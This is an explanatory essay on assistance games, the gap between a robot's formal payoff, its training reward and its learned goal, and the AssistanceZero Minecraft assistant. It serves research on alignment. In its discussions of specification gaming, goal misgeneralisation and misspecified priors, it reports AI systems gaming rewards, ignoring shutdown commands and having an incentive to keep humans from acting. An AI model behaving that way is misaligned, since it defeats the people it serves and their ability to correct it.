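# Assistance games and the goals that trained neural assistants learn

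## The assistance game and three meanings of the robot's objective

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine that act in the same surroundings and share one goal, which only the person knows at the start. The machine scores well exactly when the person gets what they want, so it has an incentive to find out what that is. Researchers developed the model in the 2010s because somebody has to tell a capable machine what to aim for, and people are poor at writing down what they want. For years the worked examples were tiny. Then, in *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to play an assistance game with an enormous number of possible goals, in which it helped people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. Such a network is a product of its training, and the payoffs in the game's definition don't determine whether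 it aims at the person's goal in every situation it meets.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. By the early 2010s many researchers hoped to infer that purpose from human behaviour through inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing that happens, and searches for behaviour that collects a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by a researcher who joined this work as a student in 2017, describes the naive version of the plan, which was to take a large database of human behaviour, infer human values from it,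 and train an AI to maximise them.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two flaws in this. A robot that watches somebody every morning will correctly infer a desire for coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee. And the method assumes that the person goes about the task efficiently, as if alone, which leaves out explaining, demonstrating and answering questions. Their remedy was a game with two players, which they called CIRL after the paper's title. "Assistance game" is now the usual name for the wider family, and CIRL is its simplest member. (Alan Fern and co-authors had a close relative in 2014, the hidden-goal decision process, where the human is a part of the environment and not a player.)

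### How the game runs

The game starts with a random draw of an initial state of the world and a value of θ, the reward parameters, from a prior distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ, which is the information that determines what the human wants. It could be the blueprint of a house or, as Laidlaw and colleagues suggest for a programming assistant, the tests that the finished code should pass.

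At each step t, both players see the current state sₜ. The human picks an action aₜᴴ from one set and the robot picks aₜᴿ from another, since the two may have different abilities. Both then receive the same reward, R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ), and the world moves to a new state, whose probability depends on the old state and both actions.

A policy is a rule that maps what a player has observed to probabilities over that player's next action. The human's policy πᴴ can use the state and θ. The robot's policy πᴿ can use the whole history of states and actions so far, but never θ. "Receive" is bookkeeping here: in the 2016 definition the reward counts towards the robot's score without appearing among the things its policy may respond to. (If it did appear, the robot could work out a good deal about θ simply by trying things and reading the score.) A pair of policies then has a joint expected return

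J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

the average, over everything left to chance including the draw of θ, of the rewards added up from the first step to the last. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

A toy example illustrates all of this. One block lies on the ground. The human wants either a row of three blocks running to the right or a tower of three, each with probability one half, so θ has two possible values. A block in a correct place earns +1 and a block in a wrong place earns −1, with no discounting. The human places one block, then the robot places one or does nothing, and the game ends.

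Before the human moves, any placement by the robot has an expected reward of zero, because it is equally likely to gain or lose a point. If the human then puts a block to the right of the first, the robot can be certain that they want a row, since someone who wanted a tower would have lost a point by doing that. A robot that continues in whichever direction the human started earns +1 under either value of θ, so J = 2. A robot that always builds upwards gets J = 1, the same as one that does nothing. The best policy does not take θ as an input, because the human's move provides the information the robot needs.

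Once the human's policy is fixed, as it was in this example, the robot faces a single-agent problem. It sees the state of the world but not θ, and the human's moves are part of how the world behaves. This is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Rohin Shah and co-authors (2020) with showing that the two problems are equivalent: the robot's best response to a given human policy, meaning the policy with the highest J against it, is an optimal solution of that POMDP. The robot has to keep track of its belief, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. After each human action, it multiplies the old probability of each θ by the probability that a human with that θ would have acted this way, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the human in the block game puts the block in the wrong place one time in ten.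 The same move to the right now raises the probability of "row" to only 0.9, and continuing the row is worth 0.8 of a point on average. The right belief therefore depends on an assumption about how the human behaves, and a robot with a wrong assumption will draw wrong conclusions from good evidence.

The 2016 paper contains a different reduction to a POMDP, which finds the best *pair* of policies, with neither player's policy fixed in advance. The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who gives both players their policies before either has seen θ. Planning for two players who each hold private information is generally intractable. In CIRL, however, the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the coordinator's problem has just one hidden state for each combination of a world state and a value of θ. It follows that some optimal pair depends only on the current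 state and the robot's belief about θ. They concede that programming both actors is "clearly infeasible in reality", since one of them is a person. The best pair is therefore a benchmark for the most that two perfectly coordinated players could achieve.

### Why the robot's payoff is the human's reward

Giving both players one reward function addresses the coffee problem. The robot's objective is always to produce reward for the human, and learning changes only how well it can do so. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on existential risk from AI, Dylan Hadfield-Menell described what happens otherwise, when a robot that copies the reward function behind somebody's morning routine washes its own face and tries to drink the coffee. A robot that plays the assistance game would instead have the coffee ready while the person is still washing.

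The shared reward also makes teaching and learning worthwhile without anyone listing them as goals. In the paper's example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The reward gives paperclips a weight of θ, between 0 and 1, and staples a weight of 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

When θ = 0.49, the human very slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, for a reward of 1.02. The robot reasonably concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. She should do this for every θ from 41/92 (about 0.45), where the balanced plan's total of 51 starts to beat the staples plan's 92(1 − θ), up to the mirror-image limit of 51/92 on the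 paperclip side. This is active teaching, in which the human accepts a slightly worse action because of what the robot will learn from it. The robot's counterpart is active learning, such as asking what an unfamiliar button on the coffee machine does, even though asking causes a brief delay. Both are properties of good play, so a clumsy human or a badly designed robot may show neither.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in simulation, on a grid where some regions carry more reward than others. A demonstrator that ignored the learner went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond the location of the maximum. A demonstrator that chose its route to inform the robot visited several good regions. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots that had watched the informative route had lower regret, which is the shortfall in reward compared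 with a robot that knows θ. Both players were programs, so the experiment is better evidence for the mathematics than for how humans teach.

The 2016 paper distinguishes artificial agents from the employees economists have long studied, who have desires of their own and whom employers must motivate. In the paper's account, misalignment in artificial agents comes entirely from the human knowing something that the robot doesn't, and if people could characterise the correct reward function, they "could program it into an artificial agent". This is reasonable for an agent that explicitly computes J and maximises it, but a neural network is not built that way.

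### Payoff, training reward and learned goal

"The robot's objective" can mean the formal payoff, the quantity that the game assigns to the robot. In an assistance game, this equals the human's reward by definition, so no experiment could show otherwise. The same is true of anything in the robot's role. A robot that knocks over every tower still has the human's reward as its payoff, even though it collects very little of that reward.

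"The robot's objective" can also mean the training reward, the number that a training program computes and uses to update a network. This reward is easy to compute in a simulated block game, because the program drew θ itself and can score each of the network's moves against it, even though the network never sees θ. The training reward then equals the formal payoff, at least for the simulated human. With a real user, developers usually have no record of θ, so they use something they can measure, such as a rating.

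The third usage is the learned goal, the outcome that a trained policy steers towards across situations, including ones absent from its training. It has to be found by observation. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal in some setting if the behaviour can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well there, without further tuning. Several goals can pass this test at once. The test doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or desire it, so it can be applied to networks that nobody can yet interpret. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a more demanding notion, in which the network represents its goals internally, either as an explicit model of reward or as something that plays a similar role.

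In reinforcement learning, the training reward shapes the learned goal by changing the policy network's weights. A policy network is a large formula that takes in observations and outputs a probability for each possible action, and the weights are its adjustable numbers. They start out more or less random, and so does the behaviour. The training program runs the network through many episodes, records its observations and actions, and computes the reward. It then calculates which small change to each weight would make the better-rewarded actions more probable and the worse-rewarded ones less so, and applies those changes. In the block game, an untrained network might give "right" and "up" equal chances after the human places a block to the right. If it picks "right" and gets +1, the update makes "right" a little more likely after that kind of observation, while an "up" that gets −1 becomes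 less likely. After thousands of rounds, the network continues the row nearly every time.

The reward acts on the network from outside. It selects among ways of behaving, somewhat as a breeder selects among dogs, but gives the network no description of what the reward was for. A network might come to pursue reward for its own sake, but the training procedure doesn't require this, and alignment researchers disagree about how likely it is. "Build the shape the human wants" and "carry on from the last block placed" both describe well what the trained block-builder has learned. If the simulated human never errs, the two rules pick the same action in every training episode and earn the same reward, so the updates don't favor either one.

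After training, developers normally freeze the weights and ship the network without the program that computed the reward. The deployed assistant therefore receives no reward, whether the user is delighted or appalled by the wall it has just built. Some systems do keep learning in use, and some networks take a reward signal as an input, but a network that receives its score may not act on it. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the agent could observe its score falling and continued anyway.

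### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

A specification failure occurs when the training reward differs from what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow an example from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. If a vacuum robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, the policy that earns the most reward is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again, forever. The failure comes from the choice of reward, since the robot learned correctly how to maximize it.

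Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward was right. A household robot might earn reward if and only if its owner gets a cup of coffee. All through training, the owner sits at the kitchen table. Later she starts working upstairs, and the robot, which could climb the stairs, still carries a full cup to the empty table each morning because it learned to bring coffee to the table. The robot meets all three conditions in Shah and colleagues' definition: in the new situation it has the abilities that the intended goal requires, its behaviour doesn't fit that goal, and its behaviour does fit some other goal. A robot that trips on a new carpet and drops the cup would instead fail through a loss of competence. The usual remedy for incompetence is a more capable system, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that better planning can make matters worse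 when the goal is wrong.

The border between the two failures depends on how much counts as specification. DeepMind (2020) uses "task specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. By that standard, a training kitchen whose owner never leaves her chair is badly specified. This usage has some merit, since someone did choose the kitchen, but it obscures the fact that the two robots need different repairs. The vacuum robot needs another reward function, while the coffee robot could keep its reward and needs a different training environment, such as one where the owner moves about. The two faults can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes. A system may learn from a flawed reward and then generalise badly from what it learned.

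The assistance game was a response to specification failure. The robot infers θ from the person, so the designer doesn't have to write it down. Goal misgeneralisation received little attention at the time. According to the retrospective, there was little understanding in 2016 of how reinforcement learning might produce a system that optimises something other than its training reward, and people tended to attribute such discrepancies to limited capability, which they expected progress to fix. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool, and that designing a system with current technology as the solution to one would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own. His reason, which was separate from goal misgeneralisation, was that methods for tracking uncertainty about human goals were not good enough for very capable systems.

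In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that a human and an assistant play repeatedly. They measure success by the gap between the pair's total payoff and what the best joint policies would have achieved in hindsight. Such a proof covers how well a particular algorithm does on the formal payoff, under stated assumptions. A network trained by trial and error has the same formal payoff, because the game's definition assigns it to whatever plays the robot's role, but the definition does not determine what goal the network has learned.

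## What the shared payoff implies for a policy that is only nearly optimal

In an assistance game, the joint expected return J is the human's expected reward, so if a pair of policies maximises J, no other pair gives the human more reward on average. Similarly, if the assistant's policy is a best response to a particular human policy, no other assistant policy gives that human more reward on average.

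J averages over the starting states and values of θ that the prior supplies, the human policy's moves, and the simulated world's responses. Real use can differ from the simulation in all of these. Suppose the prior covers only rows and towers, but a user wants an arch. The prior gives the arch a probability of zero, so no amount of evidence will lead the robot to it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which such errors in the set of reward functions the robot considers remove its incentive to follow a shutdown command. The dynamics can also be wrong (simulated blocks may float where real ones fall), and so can the human policy, which is only a model of a person.

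A coordination problem remains even if all of those assumptions hold. Suppose the human in the block game can't place blocks and can only plant a red or a blue flag before the robot moves. In one optimal pair of policies, red means "row" and blue means "tower". In another, the colours are swapped. Both pairs earn the full point every time, but a human from one pair matched with a robot from the other loses a point every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this difficulty and leave it to future work, adding that computing an optimal pair is "not the same as 'solving'" the game.

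The guarantee applies to the policy that maximises the shared payoff, and sharing the payoff doesn't bring a trained policy any closer to that maximum. Laidlaw and colleagues trained several assistants for the same house-building game, with the same simulated human. One used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of trial-and-error learning, and a network with memory. It built 0% of the goal house on average, while another assistant, AssistanceZero, built 27%. According to the researchers, most placements early in training were wrong and lost a point, so the PPO network learned to build almost nothing.

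A trained policy is nearly optimal if the gap in J between it and the best response, ε, is small. Nobody can compute the best response in a game with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the true ε of an assistant like AssistanceZero is unknown. Comparing the policy with an assistant that sees the blueprint gives an upper bound on ε, because no assistant can do better than that one, but the bound may be far too high to be informative.

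### How a small average loss becomes a large local one

Fix the human's policy, and let π* be the best response and π the trained policy. Pick a situation C that the robot can recognise from its first observation, such as a building plot next to water, and let q be the probability of C in training. The expected return then splits into two parts:

J(π) = q · J(π | C) + (1 − q) · J(π | not C).

Write L(C) for the loss in that situation, J(π* | C) − J(π | C), and L(not C) for the loss everywhere else. If π is within ε of the best response, then

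q · L(C) + (1 − q) · L(not C) ≤ ε.

Neither loss can be negative. Suppose π did better than π* away from the water. One could then build a third policy that looks at the plot first, follows π* if there is water and π if there isn't. This is a legitimate policy for the robot, since it uses only what the robot sees, and its J would be higher than that of π*. But π* already has the highest J there is, so this is impossible. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that L(C) can't be negative either. Dropping the second term therefore leaves q · L(C) ≤ ε, or

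L(C) ≤ ε/q.

A policy can reach this limit by matching π* everywhere else and concentrating its whole loss in C, as long as the game allows a loss that large. If q is zero, meaning that training never contains C, there is no bound, because nothing the policy does in C affects J. Even an exact best response, for which ε is zero, can then do anything in C.

The argument fails if the robot can't recognise the situation. Suppose that in the block game, rows and towers are equally likely and the robot must place its block before the human moves. "Always build right" and "always build up" both have an expected return of zero from that block, and no policy does better, so both are best responses and ε is zero. Yet when the human wants a row, which is half the time, a robot that builds up does 2 points worse than one that builds right. The formula would put this loss at zero, because building up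 does 2 points better in the other half of the games and the two differences cancel in the average. When the robot can tell the situations apart, a best response is optimal in each of them separately, so no policy can make up for a loss in one situation with a gain in another.

For a worked example, suppose each house has 100 blocks and the best response places all of them correctly. A trained assistant averages 99, so ε is 1 block. It might be an assistant that gets one block wrong by omission in every house, which most people would be glad to have. Or it might build 99 houses out of 100 perfectly and contribute nothing at all to the ones by the water, which make up 1% of training. Then ε/q = 1/0.01 = 100 blocks, the entire house. (If wrong blocks cost a point, as they do in the Minecraft game, it can do worse still: it could place 100 wrong blocks, for a loss of 200, in half a percent of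 cases.)

These two assistants have the same J, but their losses differ in a lakeside town where half the plots are by the water. The assistant that leaves out one block still loses 1 block per house, while the other loses an average of 50 per house. More generally, if a situation had probability q in training and has probability p in use, a loss that averaged ε in training can average εp/q in use from that situation alone.

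Testing average performance may not reveal the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues evaluated assistants over 1,000 simulated episodes and reported the completed share of the goal with a margin of about 0.9 percentage points. Total failure on one house in 10,000 would change that share by at most a hundredth of a point, and a test of 1,000 random houses would include no such house about nine times in ten. A tester who suspects that water is the problem can test waterside plots directly, but it is much harder to test for situations that nobody has thought of. Minimax-regret training responds to the same problem by trying to reduce the largest loss across situations rather than the average loss.

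A similar bound applies partway through a game. Let q now be the probability that the trained policy reaches a particular history of moves in training. Replacing its behaviour after that history with the best possible continuation raises J by q times the improvement, ignoring discounting. The rise can't exceed ε, so the loss from that point onwards is again at most ε/q. Here q depends on how the policy itself behaves as well as on the world. If an assistant almost never knocks down a wall in training, the bound puts almost no limit on what it might do after knocking one down.

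### Regret when both players learn as they go

The human and the assistant could also learn while they play and try to limit their losses, instead of finding the best response in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved their 2026 results for such a game with T rounds. In round t, the human sees a preference θₜ and takes one action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and takes one action in response. Both receive the same reward r, between 0 and 1. The preference may change from round to round.

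Their measure of success is the α-assistance regret:

α · max Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴬ; θₜ) − Σₜ rₜ.

The maximum is over all fixed pairs of a human policy πᴴ and an assistant policy πᴬ, so the first term is α times what the best pair, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. The second term is the total reward the players received. With α = 1, the difference between the two terms would be the ordinary shortfall. The theorems use α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63. If the best pair would have averaged 0.9 per round, the guaranteed average approaches 0.57 per round, however long they play.

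On top of that permanent discount, the regret over T rounds grows at a rate of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The rate improves to T^(1/2) if the two players share a random string before the game, which gives them a common code. Over a million rounds, leaving out the constants (which grow with the number of actions), the regret is about 31,600 points at the first rate, or 0.03 per round, and 1,000 points at the second, or 0.001 per round. Both averages shrink towards zero as T grows, so researchers call such algorithms "no-regret".

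The guarantee stops at 63% because the assistant's problem is computationally hard even when it shares the human's goal. Suppose the human's actions earn nothing and work only as signals, and she has k of them. The assistant can then use at most k different responses, one per signal. Each response satisfies some of her possible preferences, so playing well means choosing the k responses that together satisfy as many of those preferences as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this result to show that no efficient algorithm can keep its regret low with a larger α unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe they are not.

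The algorithms treat an assistant policy as a list with one response for each human action. Given the list, the human can look up which of her actions leads to the best result for her current preference, so the search over pairs of policies becomes a search over lists. The more good entries a partly filled list already has, the less a new entry helps. This property, called submodularity, lets an existing method find a good list efficiently. The method starts with fractional mixtures of entries, improves them in small steps, and then rounds them to a definite list.

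The human runs this procedure herself, since she knows all the past preferences, and then acts as if the assistant were following the resulting list. The assistant hasn't seen the list and has to learn it from rewards. It keeps a separate learning program for each human action and updates only the one for the action it has just seen. The assistant has to adapt each time the human switches to a new list, so the proof bounds total regret by the regret of her procedure plus the regret from adapting. She should therefore switch rarely, on the order of √T times, and the assistant should adapt quickly. Adapting to √T switches adds regret on the order of √(T · √T), which gives T^(3/4). With the shared code, she can spell out the new list through a short sequence of actions, and the assistant can decode it without experimenting.

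This is a real guarantee for learners, and it needs no prior over preferences. It doesn't transfer to a network like the house-building assistant, though, for several reasons:

- The running time is polynomial in the number of possible preferences, which is no help when there are 10⁴⁰⁰ of them.
- Each round consists of one action by each player, and nothing carries over to the next round. A house takes hundreds of actions, and a misplaced wall stays where it is.
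- The assistant sees its reward after every round, which a deployed network normally doesn't.
- The human follows a prescribed algorithm. People don't.
- The preferences are fixed before play begins. If they can react to what the players have done, then some games with three preferences and two human actions force an average loss of at least a sixth of a point per round, whatever the learning algorithm. An assistant that influences what its user wants next could be in this position.

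The slower theorem allows any assistant algorithm that adapts at the best achievable rate, which could in principle include a neural network. But someone would have to prove that the network adapts at that rate, and the usual ways of training deep networks don't provide such a proof. A network with frozen weights might still adapt through its memory of the conversation or the game, but this would also need a proof.

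Even where all the assumptions hold, a low total regret over many rounds can hide failure in a rare situation, just as an average over houses can. A regret of 1,000 over a million rounds is compatible with complete failure in a situation that comes up 1,000 times. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that no-regret guarantees usually assume every mistake is recoverable, and that they permit arbitrarily severe mistakes as long as the average loss goes to zero. If each round instead carries some chance of an irreparable disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster altogether is the product of the chances of avoiding it in each round. With a disaster probability of 1 in 100,000 per round, the average loss looks negligible, but the chance of getting through a million rounds is about 1 in 22,000.

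Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret, not just the average, to go to zero. They prove that this generally requires the learner to keep asking a mentor for help at a rate that never falls to zero. The rate can fall to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends the approach to learners that must also collect reward, with the frequency of questions again falling towards zero. In both papers, the learner mostly acts by itself but asks when a situation is unfamiliar. The ε/q bound suggests why this helps, since a good record guarantees least in unfamiliar situations.

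### When the reward is itself an approximation

So far, we have assumed that the program scoring the network knows θ. For real users, developers often train a second model to predict the reward from ratings or comparisons. They may hope that if the learned reward is accurate on test data, a policy that maximises it will have low regret on the true reward.

Fluri and co-authors examine this hope in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They consider a decision process with finitely many states and actions, and a data distribution over state-action pairs. They measure the learned reward's error as its average absolute difference from the true reward over that distribution, divided by the true reward's range. They ask how much regret a policy can have under the true reward if it is optimal for the learned one.

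If the data give every state-action pair some probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But the required error shrinks with the probability of the rarest pair because, much as above, an average error of ε allows an error of ε/q on a pair with probability q. In a large environment, some pairs will be so rare that no realistic test could show that the error is small enough.

However small the error limit, if a bad policy's state-action pairs together make up less than that fraction of the data, some learned reward meets the limit and makes the bad policy optimal. This reward matches the true reward everywhere except on the pairs that the bad policy visits, which get the highest possible reward. Those pairs are rare enough in the data to keep the error within the limit, but the bad policy now collects the maximum reward at every step. For the house builder, the bad policy might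 be filling the whole plot with sand. If sand-filled plots make up 1 in 10,000 of the rated examples, a reward model can give them the highest possible reward and still have an average error of no more than 0.0001.

This is an existence result, so we can't infer from it how often real reward models go wrong like this. In the example of the waterside houses, the hidden weakness is harmless until someone sends the policy near water, but optimising a faulty reward itself shifts the distribution towards cases where the reward is wrong.

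Fluri and co-authors find that similar problems persist when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, as is common with language models. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows how with a small example. A language model gives bad answers 1 time in 1,000. The true reward is 0 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one. An automated judge scores good answers correctly but gives bad ones +1. On the model's own answers, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.004. Training with the usual penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and rescales, where a larger β means a weaker penalty. With β = 10, the probability of each bad answer is multiplied by about 22,000 before rescaling, and the trained model gives bad answers 96% of the time.

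The same paper shows that, under this kind of training, the regret (with the penalty included) is at most the product of β/2, the variance of the reward error on the labelled answers, and a coverage factor. The coverage factor measures how much more often the trained model, or any of a range of models between it and the ideal one, gives some answer than that answer appears in the labelled sample. In the example it is about 957, because bad answers went from 0.1% to almost 96%. A low error is informative only when the coverage factor is modest, and it can't be modest if the labelled answers come from the original model and the trained model ends up answering very differently. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose that the answers chosen for human labelling include rare ones that training might make common. In their stylised model, the number of labels this takes doesn't depend on how rare the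 bad answers are. Their method assumes that the true reward stays within a certain distance of the judge's, and they concede that typically nobody can verify this.

### What a regret bound leaves open

A regret bound on the training distribution limits the policy's average shortfall over the users, goals and surroundings sampled in training, weighted by how often each was sampled. For a recognisable situation that makes up a fraction q of training, dividing the bound by q gives a weaker limit on the average shortfall in that situation. These limits can be very useful if deployment resembles training.

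A nearly optimal payoff doesn't reveal a policy's motive. The shared payoff J depends only on what the policy does, so a robot that learned to bring coffee to the table, rather than to help the person, can have exactly zero regret in its training kitchen. Better optimisation on the same distribution can't reduce that regret, so it creates no pressure to correct the goal.

Near-optimal performance in training also does not settle how an assistant will behave in new surroundings. An assistant with very low regret must arguably understand its surroundings well, so we might predict its behaviour in new ones by assuming that it will keep acting competently. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much we could predict this way under generous assumptions. Their agent acts optimally according to an internal causal model of the world,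 that model perfectly predicts the effects of every action in training, and an observer can see the quantity that the agent maximises.

In Bellot and colleagues' running example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments after learning exactly how each affects patients' health and blood pressure. The developers then consider using it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything in the training data but disagree about which treatment is better for these new patients. An observer can conclude only that the advantage the agent attributes to the second treatment lies between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. The range narrows if the new condition was already common in training, or if the agent also learned in other relevant environments. If the observer knows which variables will change but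 not how, the agent's behaviour in training doesn't rule out any decision.

These results assume that the agent maximises the quantity it was trained on. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has learned a proxy, a notion of health that only correlates with the intended one. If the proxy indicates "healthy" in at least 90% of the cases where the intended measure does, their bounds loosen to −0.64 and 0.82. If nothing is known about how the two are related, the range is the full −1 to 1, and the training record doesn't help predict which treatment the agent will choose.

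## How a neural assistant was trained to help build houses in Minecraft

Earlier experiments with assistance games had at most about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a game too large to solve exactly but simple enough for a university lab to run for millions of steps. In their Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a human builds a house from a blueprint, and an assistant that can't see the blueprint moves around the same site and tries to help.

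### The building site

The site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At every time step, each player waits, moves one cell, places a block of any type in a chosen cell, or breaks a block. Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000 possible actions. That figure seems to include handing blocks to the other player, which matters only in a version of the game where players gather materials. Most of these actions are impossible at any given moment because the cell is out of reach or has no block to break. The program sets the probabilities of impossible actions to zero.

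Blocks are unlimited in all the experiments. The researchers consider this harder for an assistant, because it can't help just by fetching materials. Some jobs still need little knowledge of the goal. Almost every house needs a foundation, so an assistant can start digging early, but the final decorations depend on details that only the human knows.

The blueprints come from CraftAssist, an earlier study whose participants built whatever house they liked in Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank the larger houses to fit and kept separate sets for training and testing, so every test house was new to the assistant. Training can cover only a minute part of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints. The main assistant trained for about 8.2 million time steps, equivalent to some 5,500 games of the maximum 1,500 steps. It can help with a new house only because houses resemble one another. Walls tend to be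 straight and to stop at the same height, so the assistant can infer a good deal about the rest of a house from a few blocks.

The reward depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of block placements and removals that would turn the current site s into the blueprint θ. If s′ is the site after both players have acted, then

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

(The formula printed in the paper reverses the two distances, which would reward damage, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.) A correct placement or removal earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, whichever player is responsible. Moving and waiting earn nothing. If the human places a correct block while the assistant fills a cell that should stay empty, both players receive zero.

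A player can gain little from this reward by repeatedly undoing and redoing work, as the vacuum robot does when it dumps its dirt and cleans it up again. Placing a correct block earns a point, and breaking it loses a point. Because the training program discounts later rewards, with γ = 0.95, placing a block and then breaking it can net a twentieth of a point, but leaving it in place is worth far more. The discount also shortens the assistant's horizon, since a reward 50 steps away counts for only about 8% of its value and a game can run to 1,500 steps.

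### Why ordinary reinforcement learning produced an idle assistant

Once the human's policy is fixed, this game becomes the kind of POMDP that PPO often does well on, so Laidlaw and colleagues tried PPO first, with a simulated human that imitates recorded players. They knew PPO could learn to build, because a PPO network that could see the blueprint completed 96% of a house within five minutes. But when the blueprint was hidden, PPO produced an assistant that contributed nothing.

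The reward helps explain why. If a block has probability p of being correct, placing it has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. An untrained network picks a material and a cell almost at random, so p is close to zero and placing a block loses nearly a point on average, while waiting scores zero. The updates therefore make the network less likely to build in general, before it has learned to tell good locations from bad ones. As it builds less, the training data also contain fewer examples of correct placements.

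The reward signal is also noisy, because the assistant's score includes points that the human gained or lost, and because a sensible guess about a hidden blueprint will sometimes be wrong. PPO assistants trained on this shared reward ended up walking about and waiting, or repeatedly placing and breaking the same block.

The researchers then made three cumulative changes. First, they removed the network's memory, which unexpectedly helped a little. Next, they rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Finally, they added an auxiliary loss, an extra training signal that encourages the network to choose the right material when it places a block where the house needs one. The table gives each assistant's results over 1,000 games, all on test houses with the same simulated human.

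| Assistant | House completed by the pair | Human's place and break actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (simulated human alone) | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| … and with reward for its own actions only | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| … and with the auxiliary loss | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

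The own-action reward matters more than its small effect suggests, because it changes the assistant's incentives. Suppose a house still needs 100 blocks. Under the shared reward, the assistant earns 100 points when the house is finished, whoever places the blocks (ignoring the discount). Under the own-action reward, it earns points only for blocks it places itself, so each block the human places leaves it one fewer point to earn. It earns 30 points if the human places 70 of the blocks, and 100 if the human places none.

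Laidlaw and colleagues warn in a footnote that this version "no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous", since the assistant may have an incentive to keep the human from acting. They don't describe an assistant that did so. Still, the episode shows how a training reward can come to differ from the formal payoff. The researchers changed the reward used to update the network because the network learned so little from the correct one.

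Measuring success by the share of the house that the assistant builds has the same weakness, since an assistant that locked the human out could score 100%. The other two columns help guard against this. With a useful assistant, the pair completes at least as much of the house while the human does less, and AssistanceZero is the only assistant in the table that clearly achieves both.

The gains among the PPO variants are also fragile. An appendix lists 21 variants, including one that appears to have the same configuration as the 3.5% assistant but built 0.0% of the house. Another did net damage equal to 14.4% of the house. Like the 3.5% assistant, it had no memory and earned reward only for its own actions, but it had two auxiliary losses and lacked PPO's usual bonus for varied behaviour. The strongest PPO assistant in the main table was trained on the altered reward. Among the assistants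 in that table trained on the game's own reward, AssistanceZero built 27.0% and the better PPO network built 2.2%.

### Separating the blueprint from the decision

Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PPO had to learn to predict the finished house while also learning how to act on that prediction, all from a noisy score. AssistanceZero separates these two tasks. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in chess and Go by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The search simulates sequences of moves, explores the promising ones more, and picks a move based on the results.

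A chess program can search ahead because the rules specify what position each move leads to and what counts as winning. In this game, the next state of the site depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a blueprint the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero's network therefore learns to predict the human's actions and the reward.

The network takes in the type of block in every cell, the players' positions, which player last changed each cell, and the time. Recurrent layers, which work as a memory, carry information forward from earlier steps. The network then produces four outputs through separate sets of final layers, known as heads:

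- The **policy head** gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The **value head** estimates the total discounted reward from this point on.
- The **reward-parameter head** predicts the blueprint, as a probability for each of the ten block types in each cell.
- The **human-action head** gives a probability for each action the human could take next.

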